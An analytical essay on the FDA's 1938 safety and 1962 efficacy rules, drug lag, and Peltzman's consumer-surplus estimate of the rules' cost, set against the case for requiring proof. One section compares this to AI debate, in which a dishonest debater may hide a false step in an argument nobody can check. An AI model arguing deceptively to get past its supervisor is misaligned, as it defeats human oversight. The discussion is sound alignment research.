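# Drug lag and the cost of rejecting true claims: the 1962 proof-of-efficacy rule and AI debate

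## How drug approval and AI debate place the burden of proof

Before a company may sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. Congress imposed the safety requirement in 1938 and the efficacy requirement in 1962. Both are burden-of-proof rules, under which a claim fails unless the party making it proves it to a set standard, and nobody else has to show that it is false. Such rules stop false claims, but they also stop some true ones, because a true claim can cost more to prove than anyone will pay.

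People have disputed for half a century how many true claims the 1962 rule stopped. Critics point to drug lag, which is how much later a useful drug reaches patients than it would have under a laxer rule or in another country. Defenders answer that the rule kept out worthless and harmful products. A similar question has since come up in AI research, where debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, needs a rule for arguments that nobody can check. There are decades of records to draw on in the drug dispute, but very few for debate.

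### Proof of safety, 1938

Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the taste and colour, according to FDA historian John Swann in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children. Bren (2001), in the FDA's magazine, explains that the government could fine Massengill only for misbranding, because an elixir by definition contains alcohol and this one had none.

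Congress responded by requiring proof of safety before sale. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required a drug's sponsor, the company or body applying for its approval, to file full reports of its safety investigations. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if they showed the drug to be unsafe, or if they "do not show that such drug is safe". The last clause put the burden of proof on the sponsor, since an application could be refused even if nothing was known against the drug.

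The timetable, however, favored the company, which could sell its drug if the government did not act. An application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the Secretary postponed it, and he could not postpone it past the 180th day.

Before 1962, whether a drug did what its maker claimed was mostly a matter for the courts after the drug had gone on sale. The government could prosecute a false therapeutic claim on a label as misbranding, but it had to prove its case. Ferg and Morrow write in *The Crystallization of American Drug Law* (1972) that this did little for prescription drugs, since doctors and patients rarely saw the labelling. The FDA also considered efficacy to some extent when it judged safety. It weighed benefits against risks, so a drug that did little good had to be nearly free of risk. According to the FDA's anniversary posters, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*,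 it sometimes demanded proof that a drug for a deadly disease worked, on the ground that a worthless drug is unsafe when a proven treatment exists. Any estimate of the 1962 law's effect therefore has to compare it with this partial screening rather than with no screening at all.

### Kefauver, thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The push for an efficacy rule began with an inquiry into prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry's markups and patents. Witnesses soon raised other problems. A former company executive complained of misleading advertising and said that, worse, some of the products did not work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that covered both the economic and the medical complaints. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House gave it no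 early support.

The bill survived because of thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal had introduced in 1956. Companies sold it in more than forty countries, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month before. She found the safety studies too short and the clinical reports closer to testimonials than to well-designed studies. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the company had to resubmit, and, as Bren describes, the sixty-day clock started again. This kept the drug off the market for eighteen months, although the statute limited a review to six. By November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, had traced an outbreak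 of severe limb defects in newborns to the drug, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a revised bill, without the price controls, on 10 October.

The thalidomide episode was a fair argument for tighter control of drug trials and for ending approval by silence, which Kelsey had avoided only by restarting the clock, but it was a weak argument for the efficacy requirement, which rested on what Kefauver's witnesses had said. Daniel Henninger, who wrote *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, calls it ironic in *Drug Lag* that Congress responded to a safety problem with an efficacy requirement. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the 1938 powers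 had already kept the drug off the American market. Both points are right, but thalidomide still reached Americans. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors under the old law's exemption for experimental use, and those doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. The FDA counted 17 American children with thalidomide defects. By the FDA historian's account, about ten of those cases came from this supposed investigation and the rest from tablets that parents had brought from abroad.

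The U.S. Congress made all three changes at once in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The efficacy change required the government to refuse any drug if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would have the effect claimed on its label. The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works.

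This standard concerns the kind of evidence more than its weight. Ferg and Morrow quote the Senate report on the bill, which held that a claim backed by adequate tests should pass "even though there may be preponderant evidence to the contrary" from equally reliable studies. So in principle a drug could pass with most of the evidence against it, and another could fail even if every doctor who prescribed it was convinced it worked. Such a rule will reject some claims that are very probably true.

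The second change brought clinical testing under the FDA's control. The agency could now require reports of animal tests before anyone gave a new drug to people. It could also require signed promises from the investigating doctors to supervise their patients, and records of the clinical results. Investigators had to tell their subjects that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, though exceptions left much to the doctor's judgment.

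The 1962 amendments kept a time limit on review, although people often say they abolished it. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the sponsor a hearing, unless the two sides agreed on longer. But missing the deadline no longer allowed an unexamined drug to go on sale, as it had before 1962. Instead, a slow review kept a possibly good drug off the market.

Proof of safety was required twenty-four years before proof of efficacy, and the dispute over drug lag is mostly about the efficacy requirement. In a much-cited 1974 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 rules cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. But those rules also brought in controls on trials and ended automatic approval, so a drop in new drugs after 1962 is not enough to tell which change caused it.

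### Two errors, and four ways to lose a true claim

A regulator ruling on a claim can make two kinds of error, accepting a false claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection). Thalidomide in Germany is an example of false acceptance. Shops sold it over the counter by 1957, and its maker claimed that it was safe for pregnant women. Henninger's example of false rejection is the beta blockers, heart drugs that by his dates reached European patients in 1967 and American patients only in 1976, chiefly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. An article from the Hoover Institution uses the statistical terms, type 1 error for approving a harmful product and type 2 error for failing to approve a useful one. With the same evidence, a stricter standard reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and only better evidence reduces both.

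"Rejection" suggests an official stamping a form, and this is misleading, because true claims get lost in at least four ways.

The most obvious way the FDA can reject a true claim is to examine the evidence and refuse to approve the drug, or withdraw an existing approval. It can do this without concluding that the drug is useless. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, the FDA's commissioner had withdrawn approvals for a company's products made with citrus bioflavonoids (plant compounds) after the company submitted no controlled studies of their effectiveness. The withdrawal was a false rejection only if the products worked, and the lack of controlled studies doesn't show whether they did.

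When a drug is delayed, as the beta blockers were, the sponsor eventually proves its claim, but the patients who needed the drug in the meantime bear the loss.

A sponsor may also abandon a drug without trying to prove the claim, because the trials would cost more than the drug could earn. Economists and physicians call the result drug loss. The history *Orphans in the Market* dates the idea of the "orphaned" drug to the years of upheaval after the 1962 amendments, which required rigorous but costly clinical trials. Abandonment leaves no application or refusal on record, so a researcher looking for mistakes in the FDA's files would find only the drugs that someone thought worth submitting.

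Last, the FDA may approve a drug for a narrower use than it merits. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide only for a painful complication of leprosy, although researchers were already reporting promise against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It approved the drug for that cancer in 2006. The loss is partial because American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company cannot advertise those uses and insurers may decline to pay for them.

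### Why one kind of victim has a name

Lenz could find thalidomide's victims because the injury was rare and conspicuous, and because he could ask the mothers what they had taken. Among his patients, half of the mothers of deformed children had taken the drug in early pregnancy. The FDA was later able to identify 17 American cases.

Nobody can identify the people who died because a drug stayed off the market. Some of those who die of heart attacks while a useful drug waits for approval would have died even with the drug. At best, a statistician can estimate how many it would have saved, but not which ones. In remarks reproduced by Econlib, the economist Milton Friedman argued that, as a result, an FDA employee who turns down a drug that might have saved millions hears nothing of it, while one who approves another thalidomide loses his job. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s,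 similarly complained that Congress held countless hearings to criticise approvals.

Ferg and Morrow reply that wrong approvals attract notice because they are tragic exceptions to a record of success, and that deregulation would have let thalidomide onto the market. This does not really answer Friedman, because we cannot infer the number of invisible errors from the scarcity of visible ones. The thalidomide example also defends the safety rule, which is mostly not in dispute in the argument over drug lag.

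A better reply to Friedman is that part of the efficacy rule's benefit is as hidden as its harm, because the rule mainly targets useless drugs. The asymmetry between visible and hidden victims is sharp when a bad drug injures people in some unusual way, but much weaker when the drug merely does nothing. A patient who takes a useless pill in place of a working treatment, and dies of the disease, is as hard to identify as one who died waiting for a drug to be approved. Ferg and Morrow mention this harm, calling it a "double fraud" that deprives the buyer of both money and better treatment, but they don't apply it to Friedman's argument.

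The victims of false rejection are sometimes visible. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew what they had and that experimental drugs existed, and in October 1988 a large group of activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. But they were organised and still alive to protest, whereas most people who would have benefited from a missing drug never learn that it was possible.

### AI debate and the claim nobody can check

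AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides who wins. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot evaluate directly. Suppose the question is whether a long computer program contains a security flaw. One debater says that it does not, and breaks its case into subclaims about parts of the program. The other attacks the subclaim it thinks is false. The first must then break that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the dispute is over something small enough for the judge to check. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that a dishonest debater must include a false step somewhere and that a capable opponent will find it.

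That hope fails if the argument is so large or tangled that neither debater can find the false step, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. One remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument, so that an argument that cannot be checked earns no credit. The debater is then in the position of a drug's sponsor, the judge is in the FDA's, and a checkable argument plays the role of a controlled trial. Like the FDA's rule, this remedy can reject true claims. An honest debater loses if the only known argument for its true answer is long, sound and impossible for anyone to verify. True claims are probably lost in other ways here too. A system that training has repeatedly punished for true but unprovable answers may stop offering them, as a sponsor may abandon a drug, or may retreat to a weaker claim that it can defend.

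The drug record cannot supply an error rate for AI debate, because trials and arguments fail for different reasons. It can still be used to examine whether drug makers put forward far fewer claims once proof became compulsory, whether the 1962 rule had selectivity, meaning that it stopped false claims more often than true ones, and whether a standard that varied with the stakes would have done better. Debate researchers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can run debates on questions whose answers they already know and count the true claims that lose.

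## The case that the 1962 rule cost patients more than it saved

Sam Peltzman, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, was the first economist to estimate the monetary value of the drugs that the 1962 amendments kept from Americans. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he compared what buyers had lost because useful drugs never appeared with what they had saved by not buying useless ones, and concluded that the losses were far larger. Critics of the efficacy requirement have since relied on this article or on the longer study behind it, which he published as a monograph in 1974.

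Peltzman granted that a fall in the number of new drugs did not by itself prove that the 1962 amendments had harmed patients. Kefauver's witnesses had claimed that companies were selling doctors expensive drugs that did not work, and a law that blocked only those drugs would reduce the number of new drugs while helping patients. The amendments could therefore have been a net benefit if Americans had been wasting a lot of money on ineffective new drugs and if the law blocked mainly those drugs. Peltzman argued that neither condition held.

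### Twenty-five missing drugs a year

Peltzman counted new chemical entities (NCEs), which are drugs containing a single chemical formula not previously marketed. Almost all the important advances are NCEs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 NCEs a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94.

To find out how much of this the law had caused, Peltzman modelled what companies would have done without it. In the model, companies want more drug formulas on the market when they expect to sell more prescriptions. Each year they close part of the gap between the number of formulas they want and the number they already have. They estimate future sales from current prescriptions and spending on doctors. Because a new drug took about two years to develop before 1962, he related each year's NCEs to prescriptions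 and spending two years earlier.

He fitted the model to the years 1948–62 and estimated that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model explained 80 percent of the year-to-year variation in NCEs. It also tracked the fall from 63 NCEs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. According to the model, this was an ordinary trough from which the industry was due to recover, rather than a sign that innovation was already collapsing when Congress acted.

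Using market data for the years after 1962, Peltzman's model predicted about 41 NCEs a year. The actual number was about 25 a year fewer, a shortfall of some 200 drugs by 1970. As a check, he fitted a simpler version to 42 separate drug markets in 1960–62. It predicted that output in 1963–70 would be 106 percent of the 1960–62 average, but the actual figure was 43 percent. He concluded that the amendments accounted for the whole decline.

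That is a strong conclusion to draw from fifteen yearly observations. The model also has no term for the state of science, so if researchers had been running out of promising leads after 1962, it would have attributed the resulting decline to the law. Peltzman supported his conclusion with a brief comparison with Britain, and much of the later argument about the cause of the decline has depended on such comparisons.

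Peltzman's mechanism was at least plausible. If the rule made drugs more expensive and slower to develop, companies would drop some they would once have developed. Before 1960, research spending per new drug had been rising by 14.8 percent a year after inflation. Peltzman extended that trend and found that actual spending in 1965–69 was about double the projected figure. He counted a new combination as 0.30 of a new chemical entity and a new dosage form as 0.16, in line with their relative development costs. The extra spending came to between $5 million and $10 million a drug, roughly a year's sales for a fairly successful product. He also estimated an added delay of two years or more before a drug earned anything.

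### Why two demand curves measure waste

Economists measure a product's value to its buyers by consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay for it minus what they did pay. They can work out what buyers would have been willing to pay from a demand curve, which shows how much people will buy at each price. Peltzman treated doctor and patient as one buyer and drew two demand curves for the same new drug, one for its launch, when the buyer has only the maker's claims and FDA approval to go on, and one for after the buyer has used it for some years.

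An example with invented numbers shows why the gap between the curves matters. Suppose a prescription costs $5. Advertising leads buyers to value the first prescription at $15 and each later one at a dollar less, so they buy ten, expecting $50 of surplus. They then learn from experience that the first was worth only $11, and each later one a dollar less. Had they known, they would have bought six, with a surplus of $18. The other four cost $20 and were worth $12, so buyers wasted $8. A regulator who told them the truth at the start would save them that $8 in every period until they found out for themselves.

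Lower demand for new drugs at launch after 1962 could mean that the law had removed false hopes, or that it had removed useful drugs and useful knowledge. Companies could now advertise only the effects they had proved to the FDA, and fewer companies were selling new drugs and explaining them to doctors. If buyers took six prescriptions instead of ten because nobody had told them about a real benefit, the law would have cost them $32 of surplus in every period.

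Peltzman distinguished between these possibilities by looking at how the older drugs sold over time. If advertising had fooled buyers before 1962, demand for the drugs of that time should have fallen as buyers learned the truth, and fallen faster than demand for drugs that the FDA had vetted. If buyers had judged correctly, demand should have held up. He compared sales one year and four years after launch. He chose four years partly because few of the post-1962 drugs had been on sale for longer.

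### From market shares to dollars

The sales figures came from a national sample of pharmacies, which grouped drugs into therapeutic categories such as penicillins or painkillers. For each category with important new drugs, Peltzman related the new drugs' share of prescriptions to their price relative to older drugs in the category. The line he settled on for the years before the amendments was:

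share = 0.3503 − 0.1871 × relative price

He subtracted a further 0.0903 for the years after the amendments. New drugs had not become relatively more expensive, so the fall in their share meant that demand for them had weakened.

Surplus is the area of the triangle between this line and the price that buyers paid. Before the amendments the line reached a share of zero at a relative price of 1.872, which means that nobody would have bought new drugs at 1.872 times the price of old ones. Buyers actually paid 1.199 times the price of old ones, and new drugs took 12.59 percent of prescriptions. Categories with new drugs made up 23.5 percent of a prescription market worth $5.2 billion in 1970, or $1,222 million. The surplus from one year's NCEs is then:

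½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 × $1,222 million ≈ $51.8 million a year

Peltzman's figure is $51.9 million, and the difference is due to rounding. The same formula gives $9.9 million for the years after the amendments, when new drugs made up only 5.54 percent of prescriptions. The share fell by little more than half, but surplus fell by about four-fifths because the area of the triangle varies with the square of the share. Much of the estimated loss therefore comes from assuming that demand is a straight line with an unchanged slope.

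The difference is $42 million a year for each year's new drugs. Because a good drug stays useful, Peltzman treated the $42 million as an annual loss that continues forever and discounted it at 10 percent a year, about the long-run return on shares. That made the loss $420 million for each year the amendments were in force.

From this he had to subtract whatever the law had saved buyers on disappointing drugs. The NCEs of 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch, while their relative price fell from 1.414 to 1.327. Buyers were taking the same quantity at a lower price, so the demand line had dropped by 0.087. For the post-1962 drugs it had dropped by 0.026. These changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but Peltzman attributed the whole difference, 0.061, to buyers who had been misled before 1962. The waste is the area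 of a triangle 0.061 high and 0.0114 wide (0.061 × 0.1871), multiplied by $1,222 million. That gives ½ × 0.061 × 0.0114 × $1,222 million, or about $0.4 million a year.

| Value to buyers of one year's NCEs | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus as buyers saw it at launch, per year | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Waste in the first year | $0.4 million | assumed to be zero |
| True surplus less waste, first year | $42.6 million | $9.9 million |
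| True surplus less waste, fourth year | $63.2 million | $9.4 million |
| Present value if benefits last for ever | $491.0 million | $82.4 million |
| Present value if benefits last 15 years | $397.3 million | $67.3 million |

The net loss comes to about $409 million a year if a drug's benefits never end and $330 million if they last fifteen years. Peltzman likened it to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on every prescription. The pre-1962 figures rise from $42.6 million to $63.2 million, even though demand for those drugs was slightly falling, because sales had become more unevenly spread between categories and a formula that squares market shares gives a larger result when shares are uneven. He warned readers to treat all these numbers as orders of magnitude.

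Waste also grows with the square of the gap between the two curves, so a mild disappointment adds almost none. Rerunning Peltzman's formula with larger gaps shows that buyers' first impressions would have had to overshoot by about 0.27, more than four times what he measured, for the pre-1962 drugs to do buyers as little good in their first year as the post-1962 drugs did. The argument depends on whether four years of sales would have exposed an error of that size. If doctors and patients could go on believing in a useless drug indefinitely, its sales would hold up, and his method would count their spending as a benefit.

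He also estimated the loss without the demand curves, by treating the extra research cost of each drug as a price rise. Counting combinations and dosage forms at the reduced weights, companies produced the equivalent of 36.1 NCEs a year after 1962, at $13.4 million each. Without the law he expected 129.9, at $6.9 million each. Buyers paid $6.5 million more for each of the 36.1, and lost on average half that amount on each of the 93.8 that companies no longer developed. The total loss is about $540 million using the averages, or $523 million when he calculated it year by year. This is some $100 million more than the estimate from the demand curves, though the two estimates aren't fully independent, because the expected number of drugs comes from the same model of innovation.

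He also estimated a smaller loss of about $50 million a year because there were fewer new drugs to compete with old ones and hold their prices down. His first estimate, based on yearly prices, implied that drug prices should have risen 2.5 percentage points a year faster for every twenty NCEs lost. Price growth had slowed after 1962, so he used a much smaller effect from a comparison between drug categories.

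### Checking the buyers against the experts

A skeptic could object that the law was meant to protect ordinary doctors and patients, and that their purchases cannot show whether they needed protection. So Peltzman looked for buyers and judges who knew more.

He began with hospitals, where specialist committees often decide which drugs to stock. One year after launch, the new drugs of 1960–62 had taken 14.0 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6 percent inside. For drugs launched after the amendments, the shares were 4.7 percent outside and 4.9 percent inside. These figures strongly support the law. Expert buyers had apparently avoided the dubious drugs all along, and after 1962 ordinary buyers could no longer buy them.

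The fourth-year figures count against this reading. If the experts had been right, ordinary buyers would have moved down towards the hospitals' level as they learned. Instead, the hospitals more than doubled their share for the 1960–62 drugs, to 11.8 percent, while the share outside hospitals stayed at 13.6 percent. Peltzman called the results difficult to understand and suggested that large institutions might be timid, or committees slow. The check is weaker than it looks, because many of the same physicians prescribe in both places, and hospital doctors may have picked up the habits of their colleagues outside. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that informed buyers had recognized that the pre-1962 drugs were less effective than claimed.

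Peltzman next used formularies, the lists of drugs that state public-assistance programmes would pay for. California and Illinois drew theirs up with the help of pharmacologists. If the FDA had been weeding out ineffective drugs since 1962, a larger fraction of the later drugs should have made the lists. Illinois listed 31 percent of the NCEs from 1946–62 (158 of 516) and 27 percent of those from 1964–70 (31 of 113), a difference that could easily be chance. California listed 43 percent of the earlier group (221 of 516) and 29 percent of the later one (33 of 113), so the older drugs did better there. When Peltzman dropped the newest drugs, in case officials were slow to add them, the gap in California shrank to the edge of statistical significance.

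I would not put much weight on this test in either direction. A formulary lists the cheapest effective remedies for common complaints, so a drug can be left off because it treats something rare. Older drugs have also had more time to become familiar to the committee.

Peltzman's most informative check used *AMA Drug Evaluations*, in which the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs reviewed what pharmacologists had published on each drug. He found reviews of 80 of the 111 NCEs introduced in 1960–62 and 94 of the 113 introduced in 1964–70. He classed a drug as ineffective if the council called it so, or even if it only found the clinical evidence incomplete. He put a drug in a second, doubtful group if something cheaper seemed to work as well or better for any important use. He rated the rest effective, which came to 64 of the 80 earlier drugs and 85 of the 94 later ones. The number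 he classed as ineffective fell from 8 to 2.

A difference of that size would come up by chance about seven times in a hundred. Peltzman conceded that this was the strongest sign in his data that the law worked. To estimate the waste, he counted all spending on the ineffective group, plus the overpayment on the other doubtful drugs. This came to $17.3 million a year for the pre-1962 drugs and $3.4 million for the later ones. If buyers had kept wasting money at that rate forever, the law would have been saving them $139 million on each year's drugs. But the doubtful drugs were losing 12.9 percent of their market share each year and their prices were falling, so he thought $56 million was more realistic. Both figures are well below the $330–400 million he had on the cost side. Even a law that eliminated all the waste on pre-1962 drugs would have saved only $173 million.

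### An arbitrary quota

Peltzman concluded from these checks that waste had consumed about a third of the surplus from new drugs both before and after 1962. He thought the amendments had reduced waste simply because they had reduced everything. He wrote that none of his data would have looked very different if the government had put "an arbitrary marketing quota" on new drugs in 1962 instead of regulating them in detail.

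His explanation was that buyers had already been turning away from ineffective drugs. The sixteen doubtful drugs of 1960–62 started with market shares and prices much like those of other new drugs, but they quickly lost market share while the good ones kept theirs. A company was less likely to recover its investment in a drug that didn't work, so it already had reason to avoid selling one, and a regulator could add little.

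The AMA ratings don't fully support the claim, and the rule was probably somewhat selective. On those ratings, the doubtful fraction of new drugs fell from 20 percent to about 10 percent, which an arbitrary quota would have achieved only by luck. Peltzman found that waste stayed at one-third of surplus, but surplus had collapsed, partly because of his straight-line demand curve. As a share of spending on new drugs, waste fell from roughly a tenth to a twentieth, estimated from his shares and prices. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, a sympathetic reassessment by a University of Chicago economist, describes the doubtful drugs as taking a slightly larger percentage of sales after 1962, but Peltzman's figure is a percentage of surplus.

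The net loss remains after this correction because it depends mainly on how few ineffective drugs there were to stop. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), a survey for the American Enterprise Institute, reports that Peltzman's longer study put the ineffective fraction of pre-1962 new chemical entities at about 10 percent at most. Ten percent of 41 is about four drugs a year, while 25 a year were missing.

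The remaining question is whether the missing drugs would have mattered to patients. The FDA held that the decline was mostly in drugs that offered little or no therapeutic gain. Grabowski thought this hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that the average important new drug captured about a tenth of one percent of all prescriptions both before and after 1962. If companies had stopped making only the trivial drugs, the remaining ones should have sold better on average. But sales are an imperfect guide to medical importance, since a drug for a rare and deadly disease would sell little.

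### Which way the assumptions lean

Peltzman said that whenever he had to choose between procedures, he tried to favour the law. He often did, but some of his choices work against it.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimated loss |
|---|---|
| If post-1962 drugs gain buyers over time, the FDA's early limits on claims had cost nothing | Lowers it, since buyers may have missed real benefits at first |
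| Any extra fall in demand for pre-1962 drugs was due to misled buyers | Lowers it, since the fall could be chance |
| Combinations and other new products that were not NCEs gave buyers no surplus | Lowers it, but also leaves out any money wasted on them |
| Hospital purchases count for nothing | Lowers it, since hospitals bought about a third as much as pharmacies |
| The launches of 1960–62 represent the years before the law | Lowers it, since they ran about 10 percent below the earlier average |
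| Buyers learn a drug's true worth within four years | Raises it, if they often fail to |
| The amendments caused the entire shortfall in NCEs | Raises it, if research had slowed for other reasons |
| A drug's benefits last for ever | Raises it by about $80 million a year compared with a 15-year life |

Peltzman's treatment of combination drugs deserves more suspicion than he gave it. The AMA's council criticised these drugs at length, usually because only one ingredient did anything for a given symptom. Peltzman acknowledged this in a footnote but said the waste would be extremely difficult to calculate. Most of the products companies launched before 1962 were combinations, and by his account new products other than new chemical entities (NCEs) sold about as much in total as the NCEs did. If the efficacy requirement did the most good among combinations, his main estimate would miss that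 benefit. He found that sales of these products held up over four years, but that is reassuring only if buyers notice when they are paying for an ingredient that does nothing.

Peltzman also left out new drug categories, because they contained no older drugs to compare with the new ones. This excluded diuretics and oral contraceptives, which both saw substantial innovation after 1962. Without them, the share of all prescriptions going to important new drugs a year after launch fell from 1.58 percent to 0.57 percent. With them, it fell from 1.77 percent to 1.18 percent. Peltzman replied that these drugs came from research done before the amendments, and that the share had fallen to 0.36 percent by 1967–70. He may well be right, but the exclusion makes the loss look larger, and he didn't list it among the choices he described as conservative.

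The size of the loss depends most on the slope of the demand line, which Peltzman estimated in two ways. When he predicted market share from price, buyers seemed to care little about price, which made new drugs look hard to replace and very valuable. When he predicted price from market share, buyers seemed ten times as responsive. Errors in the price data push the two estimates apart, and he took the midpoint, although he thought the first method was probably closer to the truth. With his market shares unchanged, the surplus formula gives a yearly loss of about $2.6 billion using the first slope and $230 million using the second. The higher figure is half of what Americans spent on prescriptions in 1970, which is hard to believe. The lower one still exceeds $139 million, the largest saving he could derive from the AMA ratings. The data therefore support a loss of very uncertain size, provided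 that buyers do learn and that the law did cause the shortfall.

### Safety, which the article leaves out

The $330–400 million figure excludes lives saved or lost through drug safety. Peltzman wrote that his method could not handle unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He referred readers to the longer study, where he concluded that counting them would make the law look worse.

*Drug Regulations* (1973), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how Peltzman compared two kinds of rare event. Two more years of drug testing might prevent a disaster like thalidomide, a benefit he valued at about $100 million. It might also delay a breakthrough like streptomycin, the antibiotic that treated tuberculosis, at a cost of around $1 billion. He argued that delaying a breakthrough was at least as likely as preventing a disaster, but he declined to turn this into a yearly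 figure because such events are too rare to predict.

The comparison is reasonable, but it rests on very few cases. The conclusion could change if the next unsafe drug were much worse than thalidomide, or if regulators could usually recognise a breakthrough and approve it quickly.

Peltzman's figures also cover all the 1962 changes together, so they cannot show how much of the loss came from the efficacy requirement. His followers have tended to overlook this limit.

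### How Friedman and others used the result

Milton Friedman had read and commented on Peltzman's work, and he cited it before the article was published. In his *Newsweek* column of 8 January 1973, he argued from it that the 1962 rules cost consumers far more than they could gain. He also suggested that perhaps the government should abolish the FDA. Peltzman's estimates aren't enough to justify abolition, because they compare two systems that both required proof of safety before sale and don't estimate what would happen without that requirement. To argue for abolition, Friedman had to rely on his other argument, about the errors for which officials get blamed.

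The column prompted Senator Gaylord Nelson to hold hearings, at which FDA officials and their supporters attacked the study. Peltzman learned of the hearings from a reporter and testified at a later session. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he faced Nelson, his staff and three economists who sided with the FDA, and came through "unscathed". The magazine clearly favored Peltzman, and the criticisms of his method were more serious than its account suggests.

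The White House quickly took up the result. Mulligan notes that the *Economic Report of the President*, the yearly statement by the president's economic advisers, cited Peltzman in 1975 as evidence that existing laws were imposing significant costs, and cited him again in 1987 and 1989. Mulligan also counts him as an influence on the economist Tomas Philipson, who found that reforms of 1992 sped up drug approvals with little loss of safety, and who later served in the Trump White House. The foreword to Grabowski's survey used Peltzman to argue that Congress should take away the FDA's power to demand proof of efficacy, on the grounds that the market had made it redundant. Grabowski himself more cautiously concluded that regulation was one of the principal causes of the decline in new drugs, and he wanted more research on whether scientific opportunities had also declined.

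The article is still where many critics start. *FDA Review*, a website that argues for loosening drug approval, calls it "the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA" in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*. Another of its pages, *Quotations*, lists sixteen economists who definitely favour a significant loosening, including Friedman and Peltzman. Its compilers report finding only three passages that don't fit the pattern, one of them by Paul Krugman. The list is good evidence of what economists who wrote about the FDA tended to think, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because people who have read the same study don't form their views independently.

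Some retellings also misstate what Peltzman found. He counted all new chemical entities, good and bad, but Econlib's encyclopedia entry on drug lag says he found that the introduction of "effective new drugs" fell from forty-three a year to sixteen. Reason's 1976 profile describes the $300–400 million as the cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. In Peltzman's article, the figure is consumer surplus, an estimate of how much more than the price buyers would have paid for those drugs, and doesn't measure cures or deaths.

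The claim that the rule cost lives as well as money has become central to the case. Charles Hooper and David Henderson wrote in the Winter 2024–2025 issue of the magazine *Regulation* that the 1962 law has led to six decades of lost lives and was a worse tragedy than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* excerpts their article. They may be right, but Peltzman's surplus figures cannot establish it. Showing it would take evidence about particular drugs, the patients who waited for them, and how many of those patients the drugs would have saved.

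## The case that required proof pays for itself

Peltzman's calculation depends on doctors and patients finding out within about four years whether a drug works. Defenders of the 1962 rule think doctors and patients often can't tell, however long they use the drug. If so, steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works, and people may go on paying for useless drugs indefinitely. Defenders also argue that companies left to themselves would run too few good trials, because the results help every doctor, including those who paid nothing towards the trial.

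### What a doctor can learn from patients

Suppose 70 percent of people with some infection recover within two weeks without treatment. A doctor who gives a useless drug to twenty patients will see about fourteen recover. If the drug raised the recovery rate to 80 percent, he would see about sixteen recover, but chance alone often produces a difference of two. To tell whether the drug worked with reasonable reliability, he would need about 290 patients on the drug and 290 without it. He would also have to assign them at random, or the healthier patients might end up in one group. Few doctors see that many cases of one disease, and a doctor who believes in a drug will not withhold it from half his patients.

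Harm can be harder still to see. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a doctor who prescribes it to 200 people has a 2 percent chance of seeing it kill one of them. If the harm appears several years later, the doctor has little reason to connect it to the drug. Lenz could trace the injuries from thalidomide because they were so unusual. If a drug causes a few more heart attacks among people who already have heart disease, those heart attacks don't stand out in the same way.

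The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), explains why the market does little to make up for this. The doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and no doctor can keep up with the medical journals, so most rely on what the manufacturer tells them. Manufacturers have little reason to be accurate when nobody can check them quickly. Patients find it hard to sue the maker of a prescription drug, and concern for reputation does not seem to be enough to keep manufacturers accurate. Seidman cites Senate testimony from 1976 that manufacturers made broader claims and gave less information about hazards in Latin America than in the United States, where the FDA controlled what they could say.

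Some defenders make the weaker claim that doctors do learn, but too slowly. Peltzman quotes a former company medical director who told Kefauver's committee that by the time doctors find out what the company knew all along about a worthless drug, it often has two new products to replace it. Peltzman's data are fair evidence against this claim. If it were true, demand for the pre-1962 drugs should have dropped noticeably within four years, and it barely did. But the data don't rule out the possibility that doctors may never learn at all.

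### Who would pay for a good trial

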